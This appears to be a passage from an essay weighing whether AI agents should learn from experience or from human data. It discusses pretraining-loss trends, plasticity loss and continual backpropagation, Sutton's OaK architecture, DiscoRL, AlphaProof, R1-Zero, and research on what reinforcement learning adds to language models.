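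*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, provides much better evidence. It reports the company's pretraining results since GPT-3.5 as log-perplexity, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms per token, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 40% for GPT-4 to 47% for the later model.

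Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures, excluding the company's internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The improvement from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the slower rate and one year at the faster rate. In response, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), showed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic's pretraining loss has also been falling.

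The acceleration may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, progress slowed because of a problem at one company and then sped up as it caught up. This gives Silver and Sutton little support, since this explanation, too, doesn't attribute the slowdown to a lack of human data.

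OpenAI's test measures how well models predict code from the company's own codebase, so a model could improve on it simply because OpenAI trained it on more code. The test also doesn't show how much of the training data was written by people. Experts are still divided. In November 2026, a panel of 12 experts convened by Stanford concluded that scaling was running short of new, high-quality data (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). The panel expected later advances to come from better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning.

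The claim of a slowdown looked stronger in 2025 than it does now. The more modest claim that AI can improve a great deal without progress in pretraining has held up better. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning.

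### Can an imitator surpass its teachers?

Silver and Sutton's most important premise, that imitation can't go beyond human knowledge, is false if taken literally. Suppose many people walk through the lamp corridor, and each remembers the colour well enough to choose the correct exit 70% of the time. A model trained to predict their choices learns to give the correct exit a probability of 70%. If it then always takes the more probable exit, it is right every time, which is better than any of the people it learned from.

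This works because the walkers' mistakes are a minority at each colour of the lamp. If most walkers shared a false belief about the lamp, the model would be wrong every time. It also couldn't learn what was behind a third exit that nobody had opened. So a model can surpass individual people by averaging out their errors, and perhaps by combining knowledge that no one person has, but it inherits the errors that most of them share. This is compatible with Silver and Sutton's claim, which is that imitation "in isolation" is unlikely to produce superhuman intelligence across many important tasks.

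They also describe human ratings as an "impenetrable ceiling", because an agent can't discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. But people can often recognise an answer they couldn't have produced, as when a mathematician checks a proof after failing for years to find one. Training on ratings can therefore take an agent beyond what its raters can do, up to the limit of what they can judge.

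Discoveries also differ in whether they require new observations. A new theorem follows from known axioms, so finding it takes search and a reliable check. Whether a new drug works can't be deduced from existing knowledge, so someone has to test it on patients. The case for learning from the real world is therefore strongest in the empirical sciences, where experience is slowest to collect.

### Does experience improve with the agent?

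In mathematics and programming, experience can clearly outgrow human data. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated a hundred million of its own. This is less clear for the fitness assistant. If a million users wore watches that took a reading every minute, they would produce about $5 \times 10^{11}$ readings a year. That is less than a five-hundredth of the number of tokens in Epoch AI's estimate, and most readings would be almost the same as the one before.

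More experience doesn't necessarily give an agent better data. The Go program KataGo still misjudged ring-shaped groups of stones after millions of practice games. A fitness assistant that settles on a plan that works fairly well will mostly collect data about that plan. For its data to keep improving, it would have to keep trying plans that might turn out worse for the user.

Even if all four premises are true, they don't imply that an agent should do without human data. It could learn from human data first and then from experience, as AlphaProof did. But Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, wants to build a system that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, with no pretraining, according to its investors Huang and Lin in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*.

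Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. They call synthetic data "a big mistake", according to Sequoia's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. They believe an agent must keep correcting its approximations because the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. Silver seems more optimistic about simulators. According to *The Shape of the Ask*, he told WIRED in April 2026 that the next major advance would come from systems that learn through action, trial and error, and simulated experience.

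## What is still missing for agents that learn throughout their lives?

For most AI systems, developers train a neural network, freeze its weights (the adjustable numbers that set how strongly its units affect each other) and then release it. An agent that followed one person for years, as Silver and Sutton propose, would have to keep changing its weights while it worked. In Sutton's *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), the agent has no special training periods, and any learning or planning it does happens at every time step.

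With current methods, developers can't produce an agent that learns throughout its life just by continuing to train it. One reason is catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old learning. A less familiar reason is loss of plasticity, in which a network that trains for long enough gets worse at learning anything new.

### Networks that gradually stop learning

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, ran the most systematic tests of this second problem. They turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a long series of tasks. In each task, a network had to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. It was trained on 600 pictures of each kind, with 250 passes through them, and tested on 100 new pictures of each before moving on to the next pair. The tasks didn't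 get harder, so a falling score meant the network was learning less well.

The networks got up to 88% of the test pictures right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did at best slightly better than a linear network, which can only add up weighted pixel values. Dohare and colleagues tried many network designs and learning rates. These affected when accuracy started to decline, but it fell severely across a wide range of them.

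In another experiment, a more modern network learned to recognise 5 kinds of object, then 10, and so on up to 100. It kept practising on the old kinds, so forgetting was not the issue. At each stage, the researchers compared it with a new network trained from scratch on the same pictures. The earlier training helped at first, but after 40 kinds of object it became a handicap. By the end, the older network's accuracy was 5% lower than the new one's. This fits with how companies usually handle a lot of new data: they discard the old network and train another on everything.

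The most important result for reinforcement learning comes from a simulated robot ant that earned reward for moving forwards efficiently. It learned with PPO, the algorithm that Ouyang and colleagues used to train language models. The researchers changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps, and the ant did well until the first change, then got worse and worse.

They then kept the friction constant for 50 million steps. The ant improved for about 3 million steps before its performance collapsed, and after 20 million it was failing in every episode. A real robot that made ten decisions a second would reach those points after about 3.5 and 23 days. Even when the floor stays the same, an agent's behaviour changes as it learns, which changes the data it collects. A custom setting of PPO's optimiser, the part that decides how far to move each weight, made the decline less severe but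 did not prevent it.

The researchers found that many units in the networks had become dormant. In a common type of network, a unit outputs zero whenever the weighted sum of its inputs is negative. If its weights drift until that sum is negative for every input, the unit always outputs zero. Standard training adjusts each weight according to its effect on the error. The weights leading into this unit no longer have any effect, so the unit can't recover. Other units had become too similar to each other to be much use.

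The team tested networks with layers of 100 to 10,000 units on handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels in a new way for each task. The smallest networks lost the most plasticity, but even the largest, which had more units to lose, lost some over 150 tasks.

### Replacing the least useful units

A network starts with random weights, so its units are all different, and training gradually uses up this variety. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps adding more. It is the same as ordinary training except that it occasionally replaces a unit that contributes little. To find such units, it keeps a running score for each one:

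$$u_i \leftarrow 0.99\,u_i + 0.01\,|h_i|\sum_k |w_{ik}|$$

Here $h_i$ is the unit's current output and $w_{ik}$ is the weight from it to unit $k$ in the next layer. For example, a unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.8 and −0.6 contributes $0.5 \times 1.4 = 0.7$. A unit with an output of 2 and outgoing weights of 0.01 and 0.02 contributes only 0.06, even though it is more active. If those values persist, the second unit is the one to replace.

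The replacement gets random incoming weights, and its outgoing weights start at zero so that it doesn't disturb what the network already does. This also gives it a score of zero, which would make it the next unit to be replaced, so the algorithm protects it for a fixed number of updates. Replacement is very slow. In the experiment with 100 kinds of object, the algorithm replaced about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates.

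Continual backpropagation did best on the photograph pairs and removed the older network's handicap in the second experiment. With a small penalty on large weights, it also kept the ant improving for all 50 million steps. Without that penalty, its performance on the ant was highly sensitive to the settings.

According to the paper's abstract, only algorithms that keep injecting diversity can maintain plasticity indefinitely. The experiments support this less clearly. L2 regularisation, the penalty on large weights, involves no randomness, yet on its own it let networks keep improving over at least 5,000 photograph tasks and largely kept the ant adapting to new floors. It did worse than continual backpropagation when the friction was constant, because the weights became too small for the ant to commit to good behaviour.

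These experiments show that plasticity loss can be cured in fairly small networks. Dohare and colleagues didn't repeat them on large language models because a single training run costs millions of dollars. They also designed the tests to isolate plasticity, so the results provide little evidence about whether a network can retain old knowledge it no longer trains on.

Other researchers have since looked for networks that don't lose plasticity in the first place. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that deep linear networks, which have many layers but can represent only linear relationships, keep their ability to learn. Such networks are too limited for most purposes, so the paper proposes a compromise in which each layer outputs both the sine and the cosine of its inputs. Wherever one of these curves is flat, the other is steep,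 so training can always adjust the weights.

Researchers still don't agree on what causes the problem. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites separate lines of work on dormant units, the curvature of the error surface that training descends, and churn, in which learning from some examples changes the network's output for others.

### Could a large enough network learn everything in advance?

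If an agent could learn all it needed before release, it wouldn't matter much that it couldn't learn afterwards. Sutton and Javed reject this possibility because of the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent in it. Their simplest argument is that the world contains other agents. Javed says in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that two of the largest systems in the world couldn't model each other, because they would be equally complex. Sutton thinks an agent does best when it keeps adjusting its approximations to fit the part of the world it is in.

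A version of the corridor shows why limited capacity can make continual learning worthwhile even in a world that never changes. Suppose there are 100 corridors, and in each one the reward is always behind the same exit, left or right, with equal numbers of both. An agent has room to remember only one exit. If it stops learning, it is right half the time. If it updates its memory whenever it is wrong, and spends 100 walks in each corridor before moving on in random order, it can be wrong only on the first walk in each corridor. That happens about half the time, so it is right on about 99.5% of walks.

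The agent that keeps learning gains more the longer it stays in one corridor. It would be right about 95% of the time with ten walks per corridor, but with only one it would do no better than the agent that had stopped learning. An agent that could remember 100 exits would need to learn each corridor only once.

So the hypothesis is hard to dispute when taken literally, but the practical conclusion depends on how much a bigger agent could store and how quickly its surroundings change. The example also doesn't establish that an agent's weights have to change, since the agent could store a single exit in a separate memory. Javed accepts that some learning can work this way but thinks an agent also needs to update its weights. He gives the example of people who lose proprioception, the sense of where one's body is. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they can learn to by watching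 their feet.

The corridors would make a poor test of continual learning, because an agent with enough memory can master them. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) proposes that in a better test, increasing an agent's capacity should never bring diminishing returns, and the best agent of any finite size should never stop learning.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) treats the agent as a small program running inside a larger computer, which is its environment. This guarantees that the world the agent has to predict is always bigger than the agent. The agent's goal is to keep adapting by learning new predictions. In a test based on this idea, ordinary deep networks struggled to keep adapting, while deep linear networks did better and improved further as they got larger. This suggests that greater capacity helps only if the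 network can continue to use it.

### Sutton's OaK architecture

Continual learning would keep an agent's knowledge up to date, but the agent also needs to organise it. Sutton proposes OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An option is a way for the agent to behave together with a rule for when to stop, such as walking until it reaches a door. The knowledge consists of predictions about what will happen if the agent follows an option.

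Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes the design as a progression of five steps that the agent repeats throughout its life. Sutton illustrated the idea in a lecture at MIT in May 2026 with a video of a baby playing with one toy after another, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). The table applies the five steps to a baby with a rattle.

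| Step | What the baby does | What an artificial agent still lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Construct a feature | Comes to recognise the rattling sound | A reliable way to build useful new features from old ones |
| Pose a subtask | Tries to make the sound happen again | Good features to base subtasks on |
| Learn an option | Learns to grasp and shake the toy until it rattles | Reliable continual deep learning |
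| Learn a model of the option | Learns how long this takes and what happens afterwards | Reliable continual deep learning |
| Plan | Shakes the rattle to get a parent's attention | A working example that uses options the agent discovered itself |

The agent invents the subtasks, so its designers don't have to foresee them. Its overall goal is still to maximise reward. It would rank features and discard those that prove useless. Once it has mastered some options, it could build new features from the results and pose harder subtasks. Sutton hopes this cycle can continue until the agent runs out of computing power.

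Options make planning easier because the agent can predict the result of several steps at once. Suppose it has to plan a route along fifty squares, and each prediction has a 99% chance of being right. If it predicts one square at a time, the chance that all fifty predictions are right is $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%. With five options that each cover ten squares, the chance is $0.99^5$, or about 95%. This assumes the agent can predict the result of an option as reliably as that of a single step, which is often realistic. For example, a traveller can be fairly sure that a flight will end in Paris without being able to predict each minute of it.

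Sutton told Sequoia Capital that his field had no instances of an agent learning a model and then planning with it, and Javed immediately added "at least not with self-discovered abstractions". Without that qualification the claim is too strong, since MuZero learned a model of chess and planned with it, and DreamerV3 practised inside a learned model of Minecraft. The qualified claim is much more defensible, because MuZero's model predicts one move at a time.

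OaK also needs a way to avoid forgetting. Sutton proposes giving each weight its own step size, which sets how far the weight moves in response to an error. If the error correction for two weights is 1 and their step sizes are 0.5 and 0.001, the first moves by 0.5 and the second by only 0.001. Old knowledge stored in weights like the second would be safe. It is hard to know which weights should have small step sizes, so the agent has to learn the step sizes too, by checking whether they lead to better predictions on later data.

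Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" if developers combine learned step sizes with replacing units, as in continual backpropagation. He may be right, but he hasn't yet shown it in a large system. Javed expects that developers would have to train a new language model from scratch, rather than adapt an existing one, so that it could learn its step sizes along with everything else.

A limited kind of continual learning is already in use. Javed gives the example of Cursor, a programming tool whose makers update its autocomplete model with data from many users at once. The variety in a large batch helps preserve what the model has already learned. An assistant that learned from one person wouldn't have this protection, and with current methods, updating a whole model after each new example can badly damage what it learned earlier.

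Sutton said at MIT that reliable continual learning has been needed for 40 years and "we don't have it yet". This was the main reason he couldn't show any large-scale examples of OaK. He nevertheless thinks the core of a generally intelligent agent might fit into about five pages of code.

### An algorithm that other agents' experience produced

Researchers designed continual backpropagation and OaK by reasoning about how learning should happen. A DeepMind team that included Silver and Satinder Singh, a co-author of the 2021 paper, instead tried to get a better learning rule from experience. They named the result DiscoRL (Oh, Kemaev et al., 2025).

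People wrote the update rule that the corridor agent followed. DiscoRL replaces such rules with a neural network, the meta-network, which receives an agent's predictions and rewards and determines how the agent should change its policy and predictions. The researchers assigned no meaning to some of the agent's predictions, so the meta-network can use them for whatever turns out to help, whereas a value estimate must predict the return.

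The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first its rule is useless. Hundreds of agents, each in its own environment, learn with the same rule. The researchers estimate how well the agents are doing and calculate which small change to the meta-network would have improved their performance. After many rounds, agents learn faster and better with the rule. The researchers can then stop changing the rule and use it to train new agents.

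*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports that the first version of the discovered rule, Disco57, scored 13.86 on the 57 Atari games used to discover it, better than earlier rules designed by people. The score is an interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results. On the usual scale for these games, random play scores 0 and the human benchmark scores 1.

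To test whether the rule worked beyond the games that produced it, Oh and colleagues also ran Disco57, unchanged, on ProcGen, whose games generate new levels automatically, and DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds. They then added both collections to the Atari games and discovered a second rule, Disco103. They tried both rules on the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Across these benchmarks, DiscoRL beat or was competitive with the best existing methods, and it improved as the team added more environments and more varied ones.

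The rule also developed uses for the predictions that had no assigned meaning. Some of them indicated that large rewards were coming, and others indicated how uncertain the agent's choices would soon become.

Disco103 transfers a way of learning rather than any skill, so an agent that uses it to learn NetHack starts with no knowledge of the game and has to practise like any other. DiscoRL is therefore good evidence for Sutton's view that experience and computation can replace researchers' ideas, in this case their ideas about how to learn. It is much weaker evidence about lifelong learning. The discovery process relied on simulators with clear rewards, the final rule no longer changes, and the reported results cover how well agents learn particular environments, not whether they could still learn after years in a changing one.

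### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company. In April it raised $1.1 billion, the largest first round of investment ever in Europe (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*). Junhyuk Oh, who worked on both AlphaStar and DiscoRL, has since joined to run its reinforcement learning research.

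Sutton and Javed announced Oak Lab in July. They had been working at Keen Technologies, the games programmer John Carmack's company. Sutton wrote in his announcement that deep learning needs "fundamentally new ideas and a thorough reworking" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*).

The companies want to build agents that learn from experience, but they disagree about where that experience should come from. Silver wants to put agents inside simulations, where they would learn to achieve goals and work together, though he wouldn't give details in WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*. Sutton says of the real world that "any simulation of it is microscopic", and that a simulator can't include things like what is going on in another person's mind.

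When Sonya Huang of Sequoia pointed out that some companies train self-driving cars mainly in simulation, Javed asked how many engineers it had taken to build the simulators. People had to notice where a simulator differed from real roads and then correct it, and he would like the agent to do this itself. He still thinks agents should learn from simulators, "but simulators they make themselves", by which he means world models that the agent can correct when they are wrong.

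The two approaches limit an agent's experience in different ways. An agent that makes ten decisions a second in the real world gets about 315 million steps of experience in a year, however much computing power its owners have. In a simulator, an agent can practise many thousands of times faster, as OpenAI Five did. Oak Lab's agents would therefore have to learn far more from each step or practise extensively in their own models. Silver's agents could have as much experience as Ineffable can pay for, but only of worlds that somebody has built. If those worlds contain no human data, the agents may also settle on conventions that people don't share, as agents have done in simpler simulations.

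The founders also differ over prior knowledge. Ineffable's plan excludes pretraining, whereas Javed says developers can do as much of it as they like, provided the model keeps learning afterwards. Sutton thinks prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". He expects people will eventually copy a robot that has already learned a great deal and let the copy continue from there.

Their hardware plans differ even more. Ineffable has chosen Google Cloud for its computing power and will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. Oak Lab is aiming for a mind with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Javed concedes that this is impossible with current technology, since just storing that many parameters would probably take more than 20 watts, but he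 expects it to be possible in five to ten years. Sutton argues in support that efficiency doubles every 18 months, so it will be about 100 times better in ten years, and a system that needs 2,000 watts today would then need only 20. Five years would bring only about a tenfold improvement, so reaching 20 watts by then would require a system that runs on 200 watts today.

Neither company appears to have published a research result by early December 2026. The evidence for their plans comes from work the founders and their colleagues did elsewhere, namely DiscoRL at DeepMind and continual backpropagation at the University of Alberta. Each supports one part of the program, but nobody has shown an agent that starts without human data, learns continually and becomes broadly capable.

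It may be hard to judge Oak Lab by its early results, because Javed expects its new methods to do worse than existing ones before they do better. He thinks this keeps large AI companies, which have products to sell, from pursuing such methods, and he may be right. Sutton's nearer-term goal is easier to check. He hopes to have "massively superior" continual deep learning within the next couple of years, and other researchers could test that with experiments like those on the photographs and the ant.

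## Do today's language models support the argument or undercut it?

Silver and Sutton cite two systems with detailed published results as signs that experience is overtaking human data: AlphaProof, which proves theorems, and DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which answers questions in mathematics, science and programming. Both improved greatly by trial and error. But both began as networks pretrained on human-written text, so anyone who thinks pretraining is the right foundation can cite them too.

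### A proof checker as an environment

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof agent uses Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, as its environment (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). The agent observes what it may assume and what it still has to prove. Each action is a tactic, a short command that carries out a logical step, such as splitting "P and Q" into a proof of P and a proof of Q. Lean rejects the tactic if it is invalid and otherwise returns the new state of the proof.

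Each tactic earns a reward of −1, so the shortest proof has the highest return. When a goal splits into parts, only the longest part counts toward the return. Parts that take 3 and 9 steps give a return of −9, while two parts of 6 steps give −6, although both total 12 steps. This gives the agent a reason to look for balanced splits.

In AlphaProof, as in AlphaZero, a network suggests actions and estimates the return, and a search uses both. But AlphaProof's network was trained on a lot of human work before it proved anything itself.

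| Stage | What the network learned from | Where it came from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | About 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, read roughly 50 times | Publicly available text |
| Imitation | About 300,000 single steps of proofs | Mathlib, a library of proofs that people wrote in Lean |
| Reinforcement learning | Its own proofs and disproofs, mixed with 10% Mathlib steps | Attempts at about 80 million problems |

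The 80 million problems also derive from human work. A version of Google's language model Gemini translated about a million ordinary mathematics problems into Lean, usually in several ways. Experts had translated about 2,500 by hand to get it started. On 50 representative problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students, the model's first translation was correct 60% of the time.

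A mistranslation is still useful because it is a precise claim that the agent can try to prove or disprove. The training system randomly chooses whether the agent tries to prove or disprove the claim on each attempt. It favours new problems and those the agent solves only sometimes, and the agent learns only from successful attempts.

Silver and Sutton's summary mentions a hundred thousand human proofs followed by a hundred million of the agent's own, but omits the pretraining text and the million human problems. Hubert and colleagues call pretraining "an essential foundation" for learning from the much smaller collection of formal proofs.

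Reinforcement learning still added a great deal. It used about 80,000 days of computing on one of Google's TPU chips, compared with about 10 for the imitation stage. The share of unfamiliar problems the agent could solve kept rising as training continued. The final agent solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with only 300 search simulations per problem, a level earlier versions couldn't reach even with vastly more search.

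AlphaProof trains again on each of the hardest problems. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, including simpler and more general ones, and a copy of the agent learns by trying to prove or disprove them. AlphaProof solved 43.7% of past non-geometry Olympiad problems with 12 chip-hours of search per problem, and 58.3% with 500 chip-days of this extra training.

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Another DeepMind program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

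AlphaProof took two to three days for each of its solutions, far longer than contestants get. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. When a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini proposed hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof solved neither of the two combinatorics problems.

So experience can take an agent well beyond the human proofs it started with. Whether AlphaProof could have got there without those proofs is much harder to test than the same question in Go, because a player making random moves will still finish a game and get a result, but random text is almost never a valid Lean proof of anything interesting.

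### R1-Zero and its pretrained model

DeepSeek skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions when it trained R1-Zero. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) say they suspected human ways of reasoning would limit what the model explored. During training, the model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. It began to check its work and try alternative approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased.

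R1-Zero's final AIME score was 77.9%, or 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 16 answers to each question. The average human competitor scored much lower.

One DeepSeek result gives some support to the suspicion about human examples. An early version of R1, DeepSeek's finished model, scored only 59.0% on the AIME after learning from a few thousand conversational examples. But Guo and colleagues attribute the low score to the small number of examples, and R1 reached 79.8% after further training, so the result doesn't show that human examples set a limit.

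R1-Zero also had weaknesses that its reward didn't penalise. Its answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers on general requests, it scored 24.7%, compared with 87.6% for R1.

Silver and Sutton quote DeepSeek on the "power and beauty" of reinforcement learning. But the DeepSeek researchers, Guo and colleagues, also conclude that pretrained models "inherently have substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks", and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computation can unlock it. If the pretrained model already had that potential, R1-Zero is weaker evidence for learning from experience than it first appears.

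### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing models trained with checkable rewards against the same models before that training. They gave each model many attempts at each problem and measured pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

A made-up example shows why the number of attempts matters. Suppose a base model, which has only been pretrained, has a 10% chance of solving each of ten problems on each attempt. After reinforcement learning, it has a 90% chance on seven of them and no chance on the other three.

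| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 63% |
| 4 | 34% | 70% |
| 12 | 72% | 70% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 70% |

When the model gets 64 attempts, the training has added no new solutions and three old ones are lost, although the training looks very successful when the model gets only one attempt.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On Minerva, a set of technical problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, reinforcement learning raised the single-attempt score on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share the model could solve in 256 attempts fell.

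With so many attempts, a model might guess an answer by luck, so the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard problems. On one set of school mathematics problems, the base model had correctly answered 25 of the hardest, and for 24 of these at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a lucky guess will hardly ever pass a full set of tests.

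By contrast, training on the written reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, enabled the model to solve more problems however many attempts it had. In these experiments, imitation added new abilities and reinforcement learning mostly made existing ones more reliable, which is nearly the opposite of what Silver and Sutton's essay would lead us to expect. However, DeepSeek-R1 had itself learned partly by reinforcement learning.

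*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for a small model. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 29 school mathematics problems that it had previously got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token. But the original model could already solve each of them within 64 random attempts. Much of the early gain in score came from learning the required answer format, but a further 2,000 training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% even when the format didn't count.

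As in the corridor, standard training has this limit because there is no success to reinforce when all of a model's attempts at a problem fail. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that these are the problems for which the model most needs new ways of reasoning. It argues that a suitable sequence of problems can take a model past the limit.

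*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) gives the clearest example of this. It used a family of artificial programming puzzles that required an unfamiliar strategy. The original 4-billion-parameter model solved none of them in 128 attempts at each. After training in stages, starting with partial credit for programs that passed some of the tests, the model solved all of the test puzzles.

The original model may have had a tiny chance of success, but if it failed 128 times on each of the 100 test puzzles, that chance was probably below one in 4,000 on average. Going from there to 100% is, for practical purposes, a new ability. The paper also cites ProRL, a method that extended what a model could do on letter puzzles that the base model handled badly.

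In long tasks, there is also little difference between gaining a new ability and becoming more reliable at an existing one. Suppose a proof needs 20 correct steps, and training raises the chance of getting each step right from 50% to 95%. The chance of completing the proof rises from about one in a million to 36%. The base model could already take every step, but it would almost certainly fail to produce the proof in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that, given enough attempts, even random tokens would contain a correct solution.

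Their results are therefore good evidence about a common form of training on fairly small, open models, and the researchers say that larger-scale training, better exploration and longer interaction might produce different results. AlphaProof also suggests this, since more search couldn't make up for missing training. Perhaps that is because its training had what the standard method lacks: a search guided by value estimates, tens of millions of problems of varying difficulty, and easier variants of the problems it couldn't solve.

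### Sutton's case against language models

In a September 2025 interview, Richard Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models were the wrong place to start. Sutton defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and he doesn't count predicting the next token as a goal because the prediction doesn't influence the text that arrives. Without a goal, he argued, no response is better than another, so nothing can show that the model's response was wrong.

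This is also why Sutton rejects the idea that pretraining supplies useful prior knowledge. Prior knowledge is an initial belief that one can later check against the truth, and he sees no such truth in a language model's training. In his view, the model learns what a person would say next rather than what will happen next. If a user responds unexpectedly, the model doesn't change.

Patel's best counterexample was mathematics. Language models had by then reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad, and their developers had clearly given them the goal of solving problems correctly. Sutton replied that "the math problems are different" because working out the consequences of assumptions is computation, more like ordinary planning, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned.

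That answer concedes that the objection about there being no right answer applies only to a model that has had no training beyond pretraining. Once DeepSeek rewards a model for correct answers, there is a right answer by Sutton's own standard, and training can test the model's earlier beliefs about mathematics.

The two also disagreed about how people learn. Sutton said infants learn by trying things, since nobody can show them how to move their muscles, and that squirrels learn without school. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare the meat safely, so each generation has to imitate its elders. Sutton agreed but called imitation a small addition to trial and error. Even if that may be true of animal intelligence, imitation is a large part of science, where nearly everyone starts from what others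 have discovered.

In a later essay, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel argued that imitation and reinforcement learning complement each other. He borrowed Ilya Sutskever's comparison of pretraining data to fossil fuels, which are limited but were not a dead end, because society could hardly have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels. He noted that AlphaGo learned from human games and was still superhuman, although AlphaZero was better. He also argued that nobody could have trained a model from scratch, by reward alone, to win Olympiad gold or write whole applications.

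Patel goes further and describes imitation as reinforcement learning with episodes one token long. This seems wrong to us, because pretraining supplies the correct token every time and the learner's guess doesn't affect what comes next. But his main argument only requires that a model of what people say makes the first rewards easier to reach, as it clearly did for R1-Zero.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a similar argument in an essay that MarketNews reposted. He argues that evolution has prepared animals, so they don't start from nothing. Developers can't repeat evolution, but they can pretrain models on the internet, which he calls "our crappy evolution". Pretraining gives a model some initial knowledge, and reinforcement learning can follow. In an interview that Willison quotes on his weblog, Karpathy compares the resulting models to ghosts rather than animals, because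 they learn by imitating what people put online.

Sutton told Patel there was never any reason in principle why starting from human knowledge had to be bad, but that in practice researchers had become attached to such methods and lost to people who relied on more scalable ones. This is a prediction about research communities, not an argument that a pretrained model can't learn from experience. The history behind the bitter lesson gives the prediction some support.

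In a July 2026 speech reported in 第一财经's *强化学习之父* (2026), Sutton called current AI very useful but said language models mainly pass on human knowledge and cannot discover knowledge independently. He argued that this is because they have no goals or rewards and can't easily check whether something is true. He cited AlphaGo and AlphaProof as evidence for learning from experience.

AlphaProof is an awkward choice for this purpose because it combines pretraining with reinforcement learning, the approach Patel and Karpathy defend. It learned from rewards and a reliable check, as Sutton recommends, but its network was first trained on next-token prediction with 300 billion tokens.

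### The proofs of 2026

Less than two months after this speech, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the equations of fluid flow can develop a singularity in finite time, meaning that the solution breaks down. The question had been open for about 90 years. An internal OpenAI model produced the proof, and the company released a version that Lean can check.

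*AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* (Conover, 2026) reports that OpenAI put thousands of agents on the Navier–Stokes problem. The agents found the proof after about 88 hours, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026). Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it.

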